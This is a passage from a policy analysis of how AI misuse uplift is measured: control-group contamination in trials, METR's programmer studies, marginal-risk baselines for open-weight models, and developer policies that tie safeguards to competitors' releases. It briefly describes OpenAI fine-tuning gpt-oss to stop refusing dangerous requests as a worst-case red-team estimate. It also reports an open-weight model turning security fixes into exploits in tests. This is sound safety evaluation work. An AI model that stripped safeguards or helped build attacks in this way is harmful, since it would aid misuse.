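None of these trials is known to have limited its control group to the resources available in the year named in a developer's framework. The baseline in OpenAI's framework is the tools available in 2021, but the control group in the company's GPT-4 study could use the internet as it was at the time. Hong and colleagues were not testing any one company's threshold, and their control group had the internet of 2025.

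This probably makes the measured uplift smaller than the uplift that OpenAI's threshold refers to, which also includes whatever novices have gained from non-AI resources since 2021. On the cell-growing task, the measured uplift is 13.6 points. Nobody has measured how many novices would have succeeded with the resources of 2021, but if it were 45%, instead of the 55.3% who succeeded without AI in 2025, the uplift over 2021 would be about 24 points. The real figure could be close to 55%, since growing cells is an old technique, or quite a bit lower if the videos that participants found so useful were recent.

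The trials don't measure uplift over a moving baseline either, because none is known to have given the control group other companies' AI models. So a developer can't use any of these results to argue that its new model adds little to what rivals already offer.

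## Can an experiment still recreate a world without recent AI?

An experiment can still measure how people do without AI tools, at least under supervision, but it can't measure how they would have done in 2021. OpenAI's framework can specify that year because a policy only has to describe the comparison, while a trial in 2026 has to carry it out. Search engines have changed since 2021, and many web pages from that year have changed or disappeared. Participants have also spent years around chatbots, and they keep what they learned from them even when researchers take the tools away.

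*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the interview study mentioned earlier, discusses contamination, in which people in the control group get hold of the tool they are supposed to do without. Other fields have the same problem, but Paskov and colleagues judge the usual remedies inadequate for language models. People in the control group of an AI trial need only a phone to use a model, whereas those in a drug trial, as one interviewee pointed out, probably couldn't get the drug if they wanted to.

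### How recent AI reaches the control group

Search engines are the most common way for AI to reach a control group, because they show AI-written answers even to people who never open a chatbot. If these answers help the control group, the experiment underestimates the uplift over a no-AI baseline. Some researchers block these answers, as Hong and colleagues did in their laboratory trial, and others leave them in.

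AI-written web pages are harder to remove because they look like any other page. McCaslin and colleagues warn that these pages make a control group less "clean". A correct AI-written tutorial probably shrinks the measured uplift, because it helps the control group more than the AI group, which could have got the same advice from the model. An incorrect tutorial could increase the measured uplift if the AI group finds the error and the control group doesn't.

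Some participants break the rules. In the earlier invented example, 15% of novices succeed with today's non-AI resources and 40% succeed with the new model, so the uplift is 25 points. Suppose a fifth of the control group secretly uses the model and gains as much from it as anyone else. The control group's success rate rises to 20%, and the measured uplift falls to 20 points. In general, if a share *k* of the control group cheats in this way,

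*measured uplift = (1 − k) × true uplift*

A smaller difference is also harder to detect. If a fifth of the control group cheats, the trial needs roughly 56% more participants to have the same chance of finding the effect. Control participants can also benefit from AI without cheating, for example if someone in the AI group passes on a tip over lunch, and this too makes the uplift look smaller.

Participants' earlier use of AI can bias the result in either direction. A student who used a chatbot to get through a biology course may know more than a similar student did in 2021, which raises the control score and understates the uplift over 2021. But someone who relies on AI may be worse at working alone than someone who never had it, which lowers the control score and overstates the uplift. Practice with chatbots also raises the AI group's score. Gupta and colleagues tried to give each of their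 three groups a similar mix of experience with language models. This makes the groups comparable with one another, but not with people in 2021.

Participants also know which group they are in, because they can tell whether they have a chatbot. People who expected to work with AI and then learn that they can't may put in less effort, which would make the uplift look larger.

### When programmers didn't want to work without AI

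The best-documented case of a control condition becoming harder to maintain comes from programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers, who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years, listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs. METR then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each of the 246 tasks, with equal probability.

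On the tasks that allowed AI, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI, but they could still use search engines, which sometimes rely on it. Becker and colleagues paid them $150 an hour and collected screen recordings, partly to check that the programmers followed the rules.

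The programmers had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). After the trial, they still thought that AI had cut the time by 20%. Becker and colleagues caution that the result does not apply to all programming, because these programmers knew their projects very well and the projects had high standards.

The programmers defined each task before the coin flip, which was an important strength of the design because AI could not influence what counted as a task. But they also chose which tasks to list, and this became a weakness once they no longer wanted to risk having to work without AI.

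In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February and called them an unreliable signal of how much AI now helps.

| Participants | Estimated change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
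| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

One reason for the doubt was that more programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR therefore lost the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

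In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 80% on the other four, or 38% overall. If the programmer submits only the first six, the trial will show a saving of 10%, however carefully METR assigns the tasks and measures the time.

Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran AI agents in the background while they worked on something else, which made it hard to report how long a task took. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. That is plausible, but METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which could also explain some of the reluctance.

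METR is considering several changes to the design. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from holding tasks back, but the work would be less realistic. If each person were assigned to use AI for everything or for nothing, they would also hold back fewer tasks, but more people might refuse to join.

Biology trials usually have fixed tasks and randomize people or groups rather than individual tasks, so they mostly avoid the problem of withheld tasks, but recruitment can still bias them. If the novices who are best at using AI won't accept a 50% chance of spending weeks without it, the trial will understate how much the model helps people like them. In a May survey report, METR (2026) suggests that trials could also become more expensive, since working without AI takes more and more extra effort.

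### Blocking sites and logging what people do

Blocking AI sites is the most direct remedy. In interviews with Paskov and colleagues, practitioners suggested restricted laptops, network-wide site blocking, and separate schedules for the two groups so that they don't meet. Some also suggested an "amnesty" after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty.

Blocking AI tools preserves the most valuable features of a trial. Both groups come from the same population, do the same tasks in the same period, and differ only by chance and by access to the model. But blocking recreates today's world without AI tools rather than the world of 2021, because it doesn't remove AI-written pages or what participants have already learned from AI. It is also less effective outside the testing room. McCaslin and colleagues point out that people may use commercial chatbots "after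 hours", which is a bigger problem in a trial that lasts weeks than in one that lasts a day.

Logging AI use helps with the rule-breaking that remains. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends tracking AI use and keeping everyone in their assigned group for the main analysis, even those who broke the rules. In the example where a fifth of the control group cheats, the main analysis gives an effect of 20 points. A second analysis can then divide that effect by the difference between the groups in the share of people who used AI. If everyone in the AI group used it, the result is 20 ÷ (1 − 0.2), which recovers the 25 points. If the logs record only half of the cheating, the result is 20 ÷ 0.9, or about 22.

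Removing the rule-breakers is riskier. They may be the most determined people in the control group, and equally determined people in the AI group would stay in because they had no rule to break. The control group would then be too weak and the measured uplift too large. Strong incentives, such as a prize for success, make the trial more like a real attempt but also give the control group a reason to cheat.

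Researchers disagree about whether a single uplift figure is worth pursuing. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a stricter significance level for new claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which requires about 70% more participants for the same chance of detecting an effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which tried out a protocol on volunteers, concludes that uplift studies should instead describe how AI changes what people do, and that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for them. It argues that regulators and designers don't currently need a single go/no-go answer. That is hard to reconcile with frameworks such as OpenAI's, in which a model either reaches a threshold or doesn't. Description is still useful when the control group is contaminated, because researchers can use chat logs and recordings to see where the help came from.

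### Searching an old copy of the web

A developer could also give the control group an archive of the web from 2021, while the AI group uses the new model and today's internet. This is the only remedy here meant to restore the resources of that year. The archive excludes AI summaries, nearly all AI-written pages, and newer papers and manuals. But participants in 2026 would still keep whatever they have learned since 2021.

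However, an archive is usually worse than the web it came from. It may lack videos, discussion threads, paywalled journal articles and pages that load their contents on request. It also needs its own search engine, and the ranking of results affects what a novice finds. These defects lower the control group's score, which makes the uplift look larger than it is. Missing videos could be a serious handicap, because participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues valued YouTube highly.

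A date filter on an ordinary search engine is much cheaper. The search engine still works well and the pages still load, but the date on a page may be wrong, or its author may have rewritten the page since then. Pages that disappeared after 2021 are missing.

Developers could measure how much archiving lowers scores by archiving today's web in the same way as the 2021 archive. Suppose 15% of novices succeed using the live web with AI blocked, and 11% succeed using the new archive. The 4-point gap comes from archiving rather than the age of the content, so the developer could add about 4 points to the score of a group that used the 2021 archive. This correction assumes that both archives have similar defects, and it requires two extra groups of participants.

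### Reusing the results of an earlier control group

Stored controls are the scores of a control group from an earlier trial. A developer that reuses them only has to recruit people who will use the new model, and participants tested in 2023 couldn't have cheated with a model from 2026. But the published biology trials described earlier all came out after ChatGPT, so they can't supply a control group from 2021.

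The main loss is random assignment, because the two groups now come from different periods:

*measured uplift = true uplift + drift*

Drift is how much better today's participants would do than the stored group if they had only the resources that group had. This includes the effect of any changes in the participants, the task and the scoring.

Suppose that people with some laboratory practice succeed 40% of the time without AI and people without it succeed 5% of the time. In the old trial, 20% of participants had practice, so the control score was 12%. In the new trial, half have practice. If the new model is useless, 22.5% will succeed with it, and comparing that with the stored score will show an uplift of 10.5 points, which is over the 10-point threshold used earlier.

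The developer could fix this by reweighting the stored results so that half the weight goes to people with practice. The stored score then becomes 22.5%, and the uplift disappears. This works only for traits the earlier researchers recorded.

Medical researchers have a similar problem with patient records that span many years. Benz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied weight loss after obesity surgery between 2005 and 2011 in *A Statistical Framework for Understanding Causal Effects that Vary by Treatment Initiation*. The patient population changed over that time, with average body mass index falling from 47.5 in January 2005 to 43.8 in December 2011. Surgical technique and ordinary care may have changed too, so a single estimate for all seven years could hide a change in how well surgery worked.

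Benz and colleagues therefore define a separate effect for each of the 84 months. They compare surgery patients with people who were eligible for surgery in the same month, then estimate how much of any change in the effect comes from the change in patients. A trial with stored controls has no control group from the same period as its participants. The method also assumes that each period contains the same kinds of people, even if in different proportions. Nobody in 2021 had years of practice with modern chatbots, so no reweighting can make a 2021 control group match today's participants in that respect.

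Uplift can also change over time as people become more practiced with chatbots. So a developer can't assume that an uplift figure from 2024 still holds, even if the original trial was flawless.

If the direction of the drift is unknown, it also limits how much a large stored group is worth. For a success rate *p*, a stored group of *n* people and a drift with standard deviation *d*, the uncertainty in the stored score is

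*variance = p(1 − p)/n + d²*

Adding people reduces the first term but not the second. The table uses a 20% success rate and converts each stored group into the number of new control participants who would give the same precision.

| People in the stored group | Worth with 2-point drift | Worth with 5-point drift | Worth with 10-point drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44 | 28 | 12 |
| 200 | 133 | 48 | 15 |
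| 1,000 | 286 | 60 | 16 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 64 | 16 |

With a typical drift of 5 points, even an unlimited number of stored results gives no more information than 64 new participants would. A developer with only one old trial also can't estimate the drift, because that requires several control groups from different years.

Changes to the task are harder to correct than changes in the participants. If an answer has become public since the old trial, the task is now easier for everyone, but scores on a replacement task can't be compared directly with the stored ones. Scoring can also drift under the same written rules, because different experts may grade more generously. For written work, the developer can keep the old answers and have today's experts grade old and new ones in random order, without telling them which are which. This may not be possible for a laboratory trial, because there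 may be no work left to regrade.

### Using an old model or asking experts

An old AI model can represent the AI of a past year. If a baseline allows the best models of 2023, as Anthropic's does for novel weapons, the control group could use GPT-4 and the other group the new model. Random assignment, the task and the scoring would stay the same. This doesn't help with OpenAI's 2021 baseline, because GPT-3 would add very little and the control group would still have the rest of today's internet.

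The old model must also be unchanged. One interviewee planning a cybersecurity trial noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues suggest that companies keep fixed versions for researchers. Open-weight models are easier to preserve, but they may not have been the best models of their year. Today's participants are also probably better at using chatbots than people were in 2023, which would raise the control group's score and understate the uplift.

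Vaccaro and colleagues recommend publishing the AI model's score when it works alone, next to the scores of people with and without it. A developer can rerun the model-only test with an old model at any time, without worrying about what participants have learned, but this test doesn't measure how much the model helps a person.

Expert estimates are the cheapest remedy and the only one that can directly address how novices would have performed in 2021. A developer could ask experienced teachers how many would have completed the task that year. The teachers' judgment may be poor, though. In METR's first trial, economics experts predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%, but AI increased it by 19%.

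The answers also depend on how the question is worded. In its 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, METR asked about the value of their work in three ways and got median gains of 1.4 to 2 times. When it asked about speed, the median was 3 times. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew people had overestimated AI's benefits before.

Expert estimates are safer if they cover only what a trial can't measure. A developer can run a trial with AI blocked and ask experts only how much non-AI resources have improved since 2021. If the trial finds an uplift of 25 points and the experts put the improvement at 2 to 8 points, the uplift over 2021 is 27 to 33 points, and the model crosses a 10-point threshold whichever expert is right. If the trial finds only 6 points, the range is 8 to 14, and whether the model crosses the threshold depends on which expert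 the developer believes.

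## Should other AI models count as part of the baseline?

Other AI models belong in the baseline when a developer wants to know what one more release would change, but only to the extent that people who would misuse AI can get the same help from them. An open-weight model of equal ability usually qualifies, but a rival's hosted chatbot with strong safeguards may not, even if it scores higher on capability tests.

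The argument for counting other models is that the baseline should reflect what would happen if the new model were withheld. If the developer in the first invented example canceled its release, novices would turn to other companies' models, and 35% of them would succeed instead of 40%. Counting other models also lowers the estimated benefits of a release, because scientists can use those models too.

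### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues turned this argument into a procedure for open-weight models in February 2024. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given steps 2 and 3.
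5. Judge how easily society could defend against the added risk, including with new defenses.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Under this procedure, an evaluator can compare the model with older technology, closed models or a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model only through the developer's servers. Comparing it with server-only access isolates the risk added by publishing the weights, while comparing it with other open-weight models measures the risk added by this particular model.

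Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and judged six of them incomplete. The biosecurity study, for example, didn't estimate the existing risk. They considered the six studies insufficient to show that open-weight models increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. An incomplete study also doesn't show that the added risk is low.

They also worked through two cases themselves. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without a person's consent, because open-weight models let people with little skill make images of a specific person. They found low marginal risk for the automated discovery of software flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at this with open-weight models, and they assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools.

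The finding about software flaws needs a date, as any baseline does. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. These were a research organization's tests, not real crimes, but they would have changed the evidence at step 4.

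Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure can't settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits. It also covers only known kinds of risk.

### The NTIA report and what followed

NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, applied the idea in a July 2024 report on open-weight models. President Biden had ordered the report in 2023. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater than in each of three comparisons:

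- the same kind of model with closed weights
- technologies other than AI, such as search engines, and less powerful AI models
- open-weight models that people can already download

Requiring all three makes this a demanding test. Suppose 15% of novices succeed with search engines and small models, 30% with existing open-weight models, and 36% with a new model that its developer hosts with safeguards. If 40% would succeed once the developer publishes the weights, publication adds 25, 10 and 4 percentage points over these alternatives, respectively. The gain over the best alternative, the hosted model, is therefore only 4 points.

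NTIA considered the comparison with existing open-weight models most relevant to policies that would restrict new ones. It also cautioned that this approach does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open-weight model just because equally unsafe systems already exist.

NTIA had little evidence. Most research covered models that were already public, which helped establish a baseline but could not measure what a future model would add. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the report as calling it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits, even with perfect forecasts of what models will be able to do. NTIA (2024) therefore recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without mandating restrictions. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* says this monitoring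 would include how long it takes for a capability of leading closed models to appear in open ones.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but government bodies in the United States and Britain now measure that lag. Governments have made less progress on restrictions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the White House's new voluntary reviews covered certain closed models for cyber risk, but apparently no open ones.

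### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Anyone can modify such a model, so a test of the released version could miss what an attacker would end up with. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the larger model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to do as well as possible on biology and cybersecurity tasks, with tools such as a web browser. They assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing power but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the modified versions.

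Wallace and colleagues emphasized the difference from existing technology more than in earlier OpenAI releases, because OpenAI could do little once the weights were public. They compared the modified model with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold.

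| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how | About equal to Kimi K2 | 1 point better |
| Errors in published procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Long-form questions | No clear difference from all three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Significantly better | Worse |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 | About equal |

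In cybersecurity, the modified model scored lower on every test than o3, the only model it was compared with. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them.

The comparison was uneven because Wallace and colleagues did not modify the other companies' models. Some of gpt-oss's lead may therefore come from its extra training, and the rivals' worst-case abilities were probably higher than their scores. This strengthens the conclusion that the release added little risk, since the uneven comparison would make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. But the study compared only test scores. As Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, a model that is easier to run or modify could add more risk than its scores suggest.

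OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded attackers couldn't modify gpt-oss-120b enough to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, and found that on most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. These results contributed to the decision to release the model.

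#### What a 2021 baseline would have implied

OpenAI's High threshold in biology includes a 2021 baseline, but the study didn't compare novices using gpt-oss with novices using the tools of 2021. OpenAI based its conclusion largely on the reasoning that o3 was below High and the modified gpt-oss was on average no better than o3. That reasoning depends on the earlier judgment about o3 being correct.

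A direct comparison with 2021 would have left out DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, which did not exist then. Everything the modified model added beyond search engines and scientific papers would have counted, and that could have been a lot for written tasks. In the 2024 figures described earlier, GPT-4o had already sharply raised novices' scores on long-form biology questions. gpt-oss-120b scores higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, 140.8 to 129.4, on the general capability index of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress.

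The claim that gpt-oss adds little to other open-weight models is therefore separate from the claim that it adds little to the tools of 2021, and the study has much better evidence for the first. This doesn't mean that OpenAI should have rated gpt-oss High, since mid-2025 models gave novices little help in the laboratory trial described earlier.

Wallace and colleagues also warned that a series of open-weight releases could lead to risk creep, and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

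### A government assessment from 2026

In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Four days before that date, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because the hosted service came first, evaluators could measure what the weights would add before they were public, which NTIA had feared would be difficult.

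The two institutes compared Kimi K3 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, and with the best closed American models. On a test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 therefore added a fair amount to the capability people could download but did not raise the highest capability available anywhere. A developer in Moonshot's position could correctly say that better models already exist, and a critic could correctly reply that none are open-weight. The institutes published both comparisons, which is more useful than choosing one.

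The baseline score is also uncertain. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published two weeks earlier, reports a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark. Kimi K3's gain over that score is more than 10 points, instead of 8. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, so a developer that relies on such a comparison should run both models in the same way.

### Why an available model may not be an equivalent one

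Two models with the same score can differ greatly in price. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, performed about as well as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5 on a set of short cyber tasks. On tasks that both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at advertised prices. For $1,000, a user could attempt 80 such tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 3,600 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If an attacker benefits from many attempts, the cheaper model adds risk that a comparison of scores would not show.

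Reliability can matter just as much. Kimi K3 and the two best closed models can all complete the whole simulated network attack, but Kimi K3 did so in one of ten attempts and the closed models in six and seven. If these rates held, a user with three attempts would have a 27% chance of at least one success with Kimi K3 and a 94% chance with a model that succeeds six times in ten. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the difference is large.

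Ease of use depends on the hardware and skill that a model requires. An open-weight model that needs a data center is harder to use than one that runs on a home computer, even if both give the same answers. So a new, smaller model could add to the risk without scoring higher than existing models.

Test scores can also make models look more alike than they are. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that the model could not have seen in training. If a developer uses an inflated public score for the existing model, the baseline will be too high and the new release will seem to add less risk than it does.

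#### A guarded rival and an unguarded one

Safeguards create the biggest difference between what a model can do and what the public can get from it. Suppose 40% of novices would succeed with a rival's hosted model if it had no safeguards, but only 20% succeed with the version the public can use. A new open-weight model, whose safeguards users can remove, would let 38% succeed. The new model adds 18 percentage points if the baseline is the rival's public version, but nothing if the baseline is the rival's model without safeguards.

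Official comparisons often measure the rival model's capability. When CAISI and AISI tested closed models against Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, they turned off the closed models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. This is the right way to compare capability, but it doesn't show how much help a malicious user could get from each model. In CAISI's separate tests of safeguards, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

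Wallace and colleagues also used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as an upper bound on what people could get by working around o3's safeguards. This makes the closed baseline as high as possible, so an open release appears to add less risk. Assuming that safeguards always work would be equally wrong, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against treating closed models as intrinsically safer. The most informative baseline would be what people get from the public version when they seriously try to misuse it.

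### When developers cite one another

Risk creep doesn't require a single company, because each developer can use the others' models as its baseline. Scores from Epoch AI's capability index show how small the steps can be:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Released | Score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 145.81 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146.46 | 0.65 |
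| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 148.22 | 1.76 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | April 2026 | 149.94 | 1.72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | April 2026 | 151.60 | 1.66 |

Each model comes from a different company than the one above it, and each score is within the previous score's margin of error. Every developer in the table could have said that its release added little to a rival's. The gains add up to 5.79 points, or about 70% of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on the same index.

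The index measures general ability, not misuse, and there is no evidence that these companies used this argument. But evaluators do make such comparisons. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. That is useful information about one model, but a reader would need the whole series to see how far open-weight models had come.

### Permanent and temporary baselines

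Publishing a model's weights permanently changes the baseline, since nobody can recall downloaded copies. A hosted model is part of the baseline only while its company keeps offering it with the same safeguards.

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws. The company planned to use the time to test and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay and then published the weights. After that, Z.ai could no longer reverse its decision, and any assessment of a new open-weight model had to include GLM-5.3 in the baseline.

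A rival's hosted model is a poor justification for publishing weights because the rival can change it later. Suppose 35% of novices succeed with the hosted model and 40% succeed with a newly released open-weight model. The release seems to add 5 percentage points. If the rival then improves its safeguards and only 20% succeed with its model, the open-weight release adds 20 points, and its developer can't withdraw it. An existing open-weight model is a firmer justification because it will still be available next year.

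The permanence of a release has some practical limits. NTIA points out that large models are more likely to need commercial data centers, so takedown requests can be more effective against them than against small ones. Defenses can also improve after a release, which would reduce the harm even though the files remain.

### How long does a comparison stay valid?

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough answer for closed ones. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI put the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, but it used different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean the gap had widened.

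For general ability, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the older closed model was not significantly better. The lag grew to six months when the open-weight model had to score higher, so the estimate depends on how "equally capable" is defined. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but notes that private tests may exaggerate it if researchers run the open models through lower-quality services.

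A finding that a closed model adds a lot beyond what open-weight models provide may hold for only about six months, if open-weight models catch up that quickly. Suppose 40% of novices succeed with a new closed model and 25% with the best open-weight one. The closed model adds 15 percentage points today, but it will add nothing once an open-weight model matches it.

A finding that a model adds little to what people can already download generally stays true longer than a finding that it adds a lot, because the older models remain available. It could stop being true if someone finds a way to get much more out of the new model than out of the old ones. It also applies only to that model, not to its successors.

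The list of comparison models can go out of date even faster. Wallace and colleagues could not include Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking in the SecureBio tests because both came out after SecureBio finished its analysis. In cybersecurity, the leading open-weight model probably changed twice between mid-June and the end of August 2026, from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 and then GLM-5.3.

There is no comparable estimate of the lag for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. In the gpt-oss study, the modified model did about as well on SecureBio's tests as o3, which OpenAI had released a little under four months earlier. This is weak evidence for deciding how often to repeat a comparison, because it comes from a single pair of models from one company, and only one of them had extra training in biology.

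## Should safeguards depend on what other developers release?

Whether a model needs safeguards shouldn't depend on other developers, because a rival's release doesn't make the model any less capable. How strong the safeguards should be is harder to decide. If people can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards prevent less harm, but they still cost the developer money and drive away users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written policies that let their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. The main worry is that such policies give every developer an excuse to follow the least careful developer.

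### Two decisions, two baselines

A developer can use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model needs safeguards and a moving baseline to decide how strong they should be. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a task with tools from 2021, and 40% can with a new model that has no safeguards. The 35-point gain is far above the 10-point threshold in the earlier examples, so the model needs safeguards whatever competitors have released.

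Now suppose a rival offers a poorly guarded model with which 30% succeed. The developer's safeguards cut success with its own model to 10%, but novices can switch to the rival's model, so 30% still succeed. If everyone uses whichever model helps more, and the rival's model is no more helpful than the developer's unguarded one, then

*reduction from safeguards = success without them − the higher of (success with them, success with the rival's model)*

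The reduction is 40 − 30 = 10 percentage points. Weaker safeguards that let 30% succeed would have achieved the same reduction, which is the argument for using a moving baseline in the second decision.

That result depends heavily on people switching. Suppose only half of the novices would switch, and the rest would stay with the developer's model because it's the one they know. Then 30% of those who switch and 10% of those who stay succeed, or 20% overall. Tightening the safeguards lowers the overall success rate from 30% to 20%, whereas it had no effect when everyone switched.

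### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

In section 4.3 of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explains when it could change its safeguards because of a competitor. The trigger is that another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

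- it assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and shares information to validate that claim

The clause affects only the second decision. The High threshold for biology keeps its 2021 baseline, so a model that crosses it is still classified as High after another developer releases a more dangerous model.

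The conditions leave a lot to OpenAI's judgment. They set no numerical threshold for "meaningfully", and overall risk would naturally be compared with the world after the rival's release, which is a moving baseline. The third condition refers to the developer that triggered the change, so OpenAI would have to be more careful than a company it had just judged careless, which may be a low standard.

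A less conspicuous provision in section 4.2 may matter more. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Among other factors, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed a threshold and any public evidence of their safeguards. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to this factor, so a rival's weak safeguards could make OpenAI's own look sufficient without anyone formally lowering a requirement or announcing a change. The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

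OpenAI doesn't appear to have used section 4.3, since it would have had to acknowledge doing so and no such acknowledgment is known. In its public decisions in 2026, OpenAI instead chose more caution. In September, it required stronger safeguards for GPT-6 Astra after rating the model Critical for cyberattacks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described pausing internal training and holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

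The clause also seems unchanged. The framework rewrite that Constantin reported in August could change it, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version by the end of November.

### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, ruled out lowering a model's safety level because of other companies' language models. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, however, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and thereby posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and invest in making the case for regulation to the US government. It didn't promise to stay more protective than the other developer, a commitment OpenAI made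 six months later.

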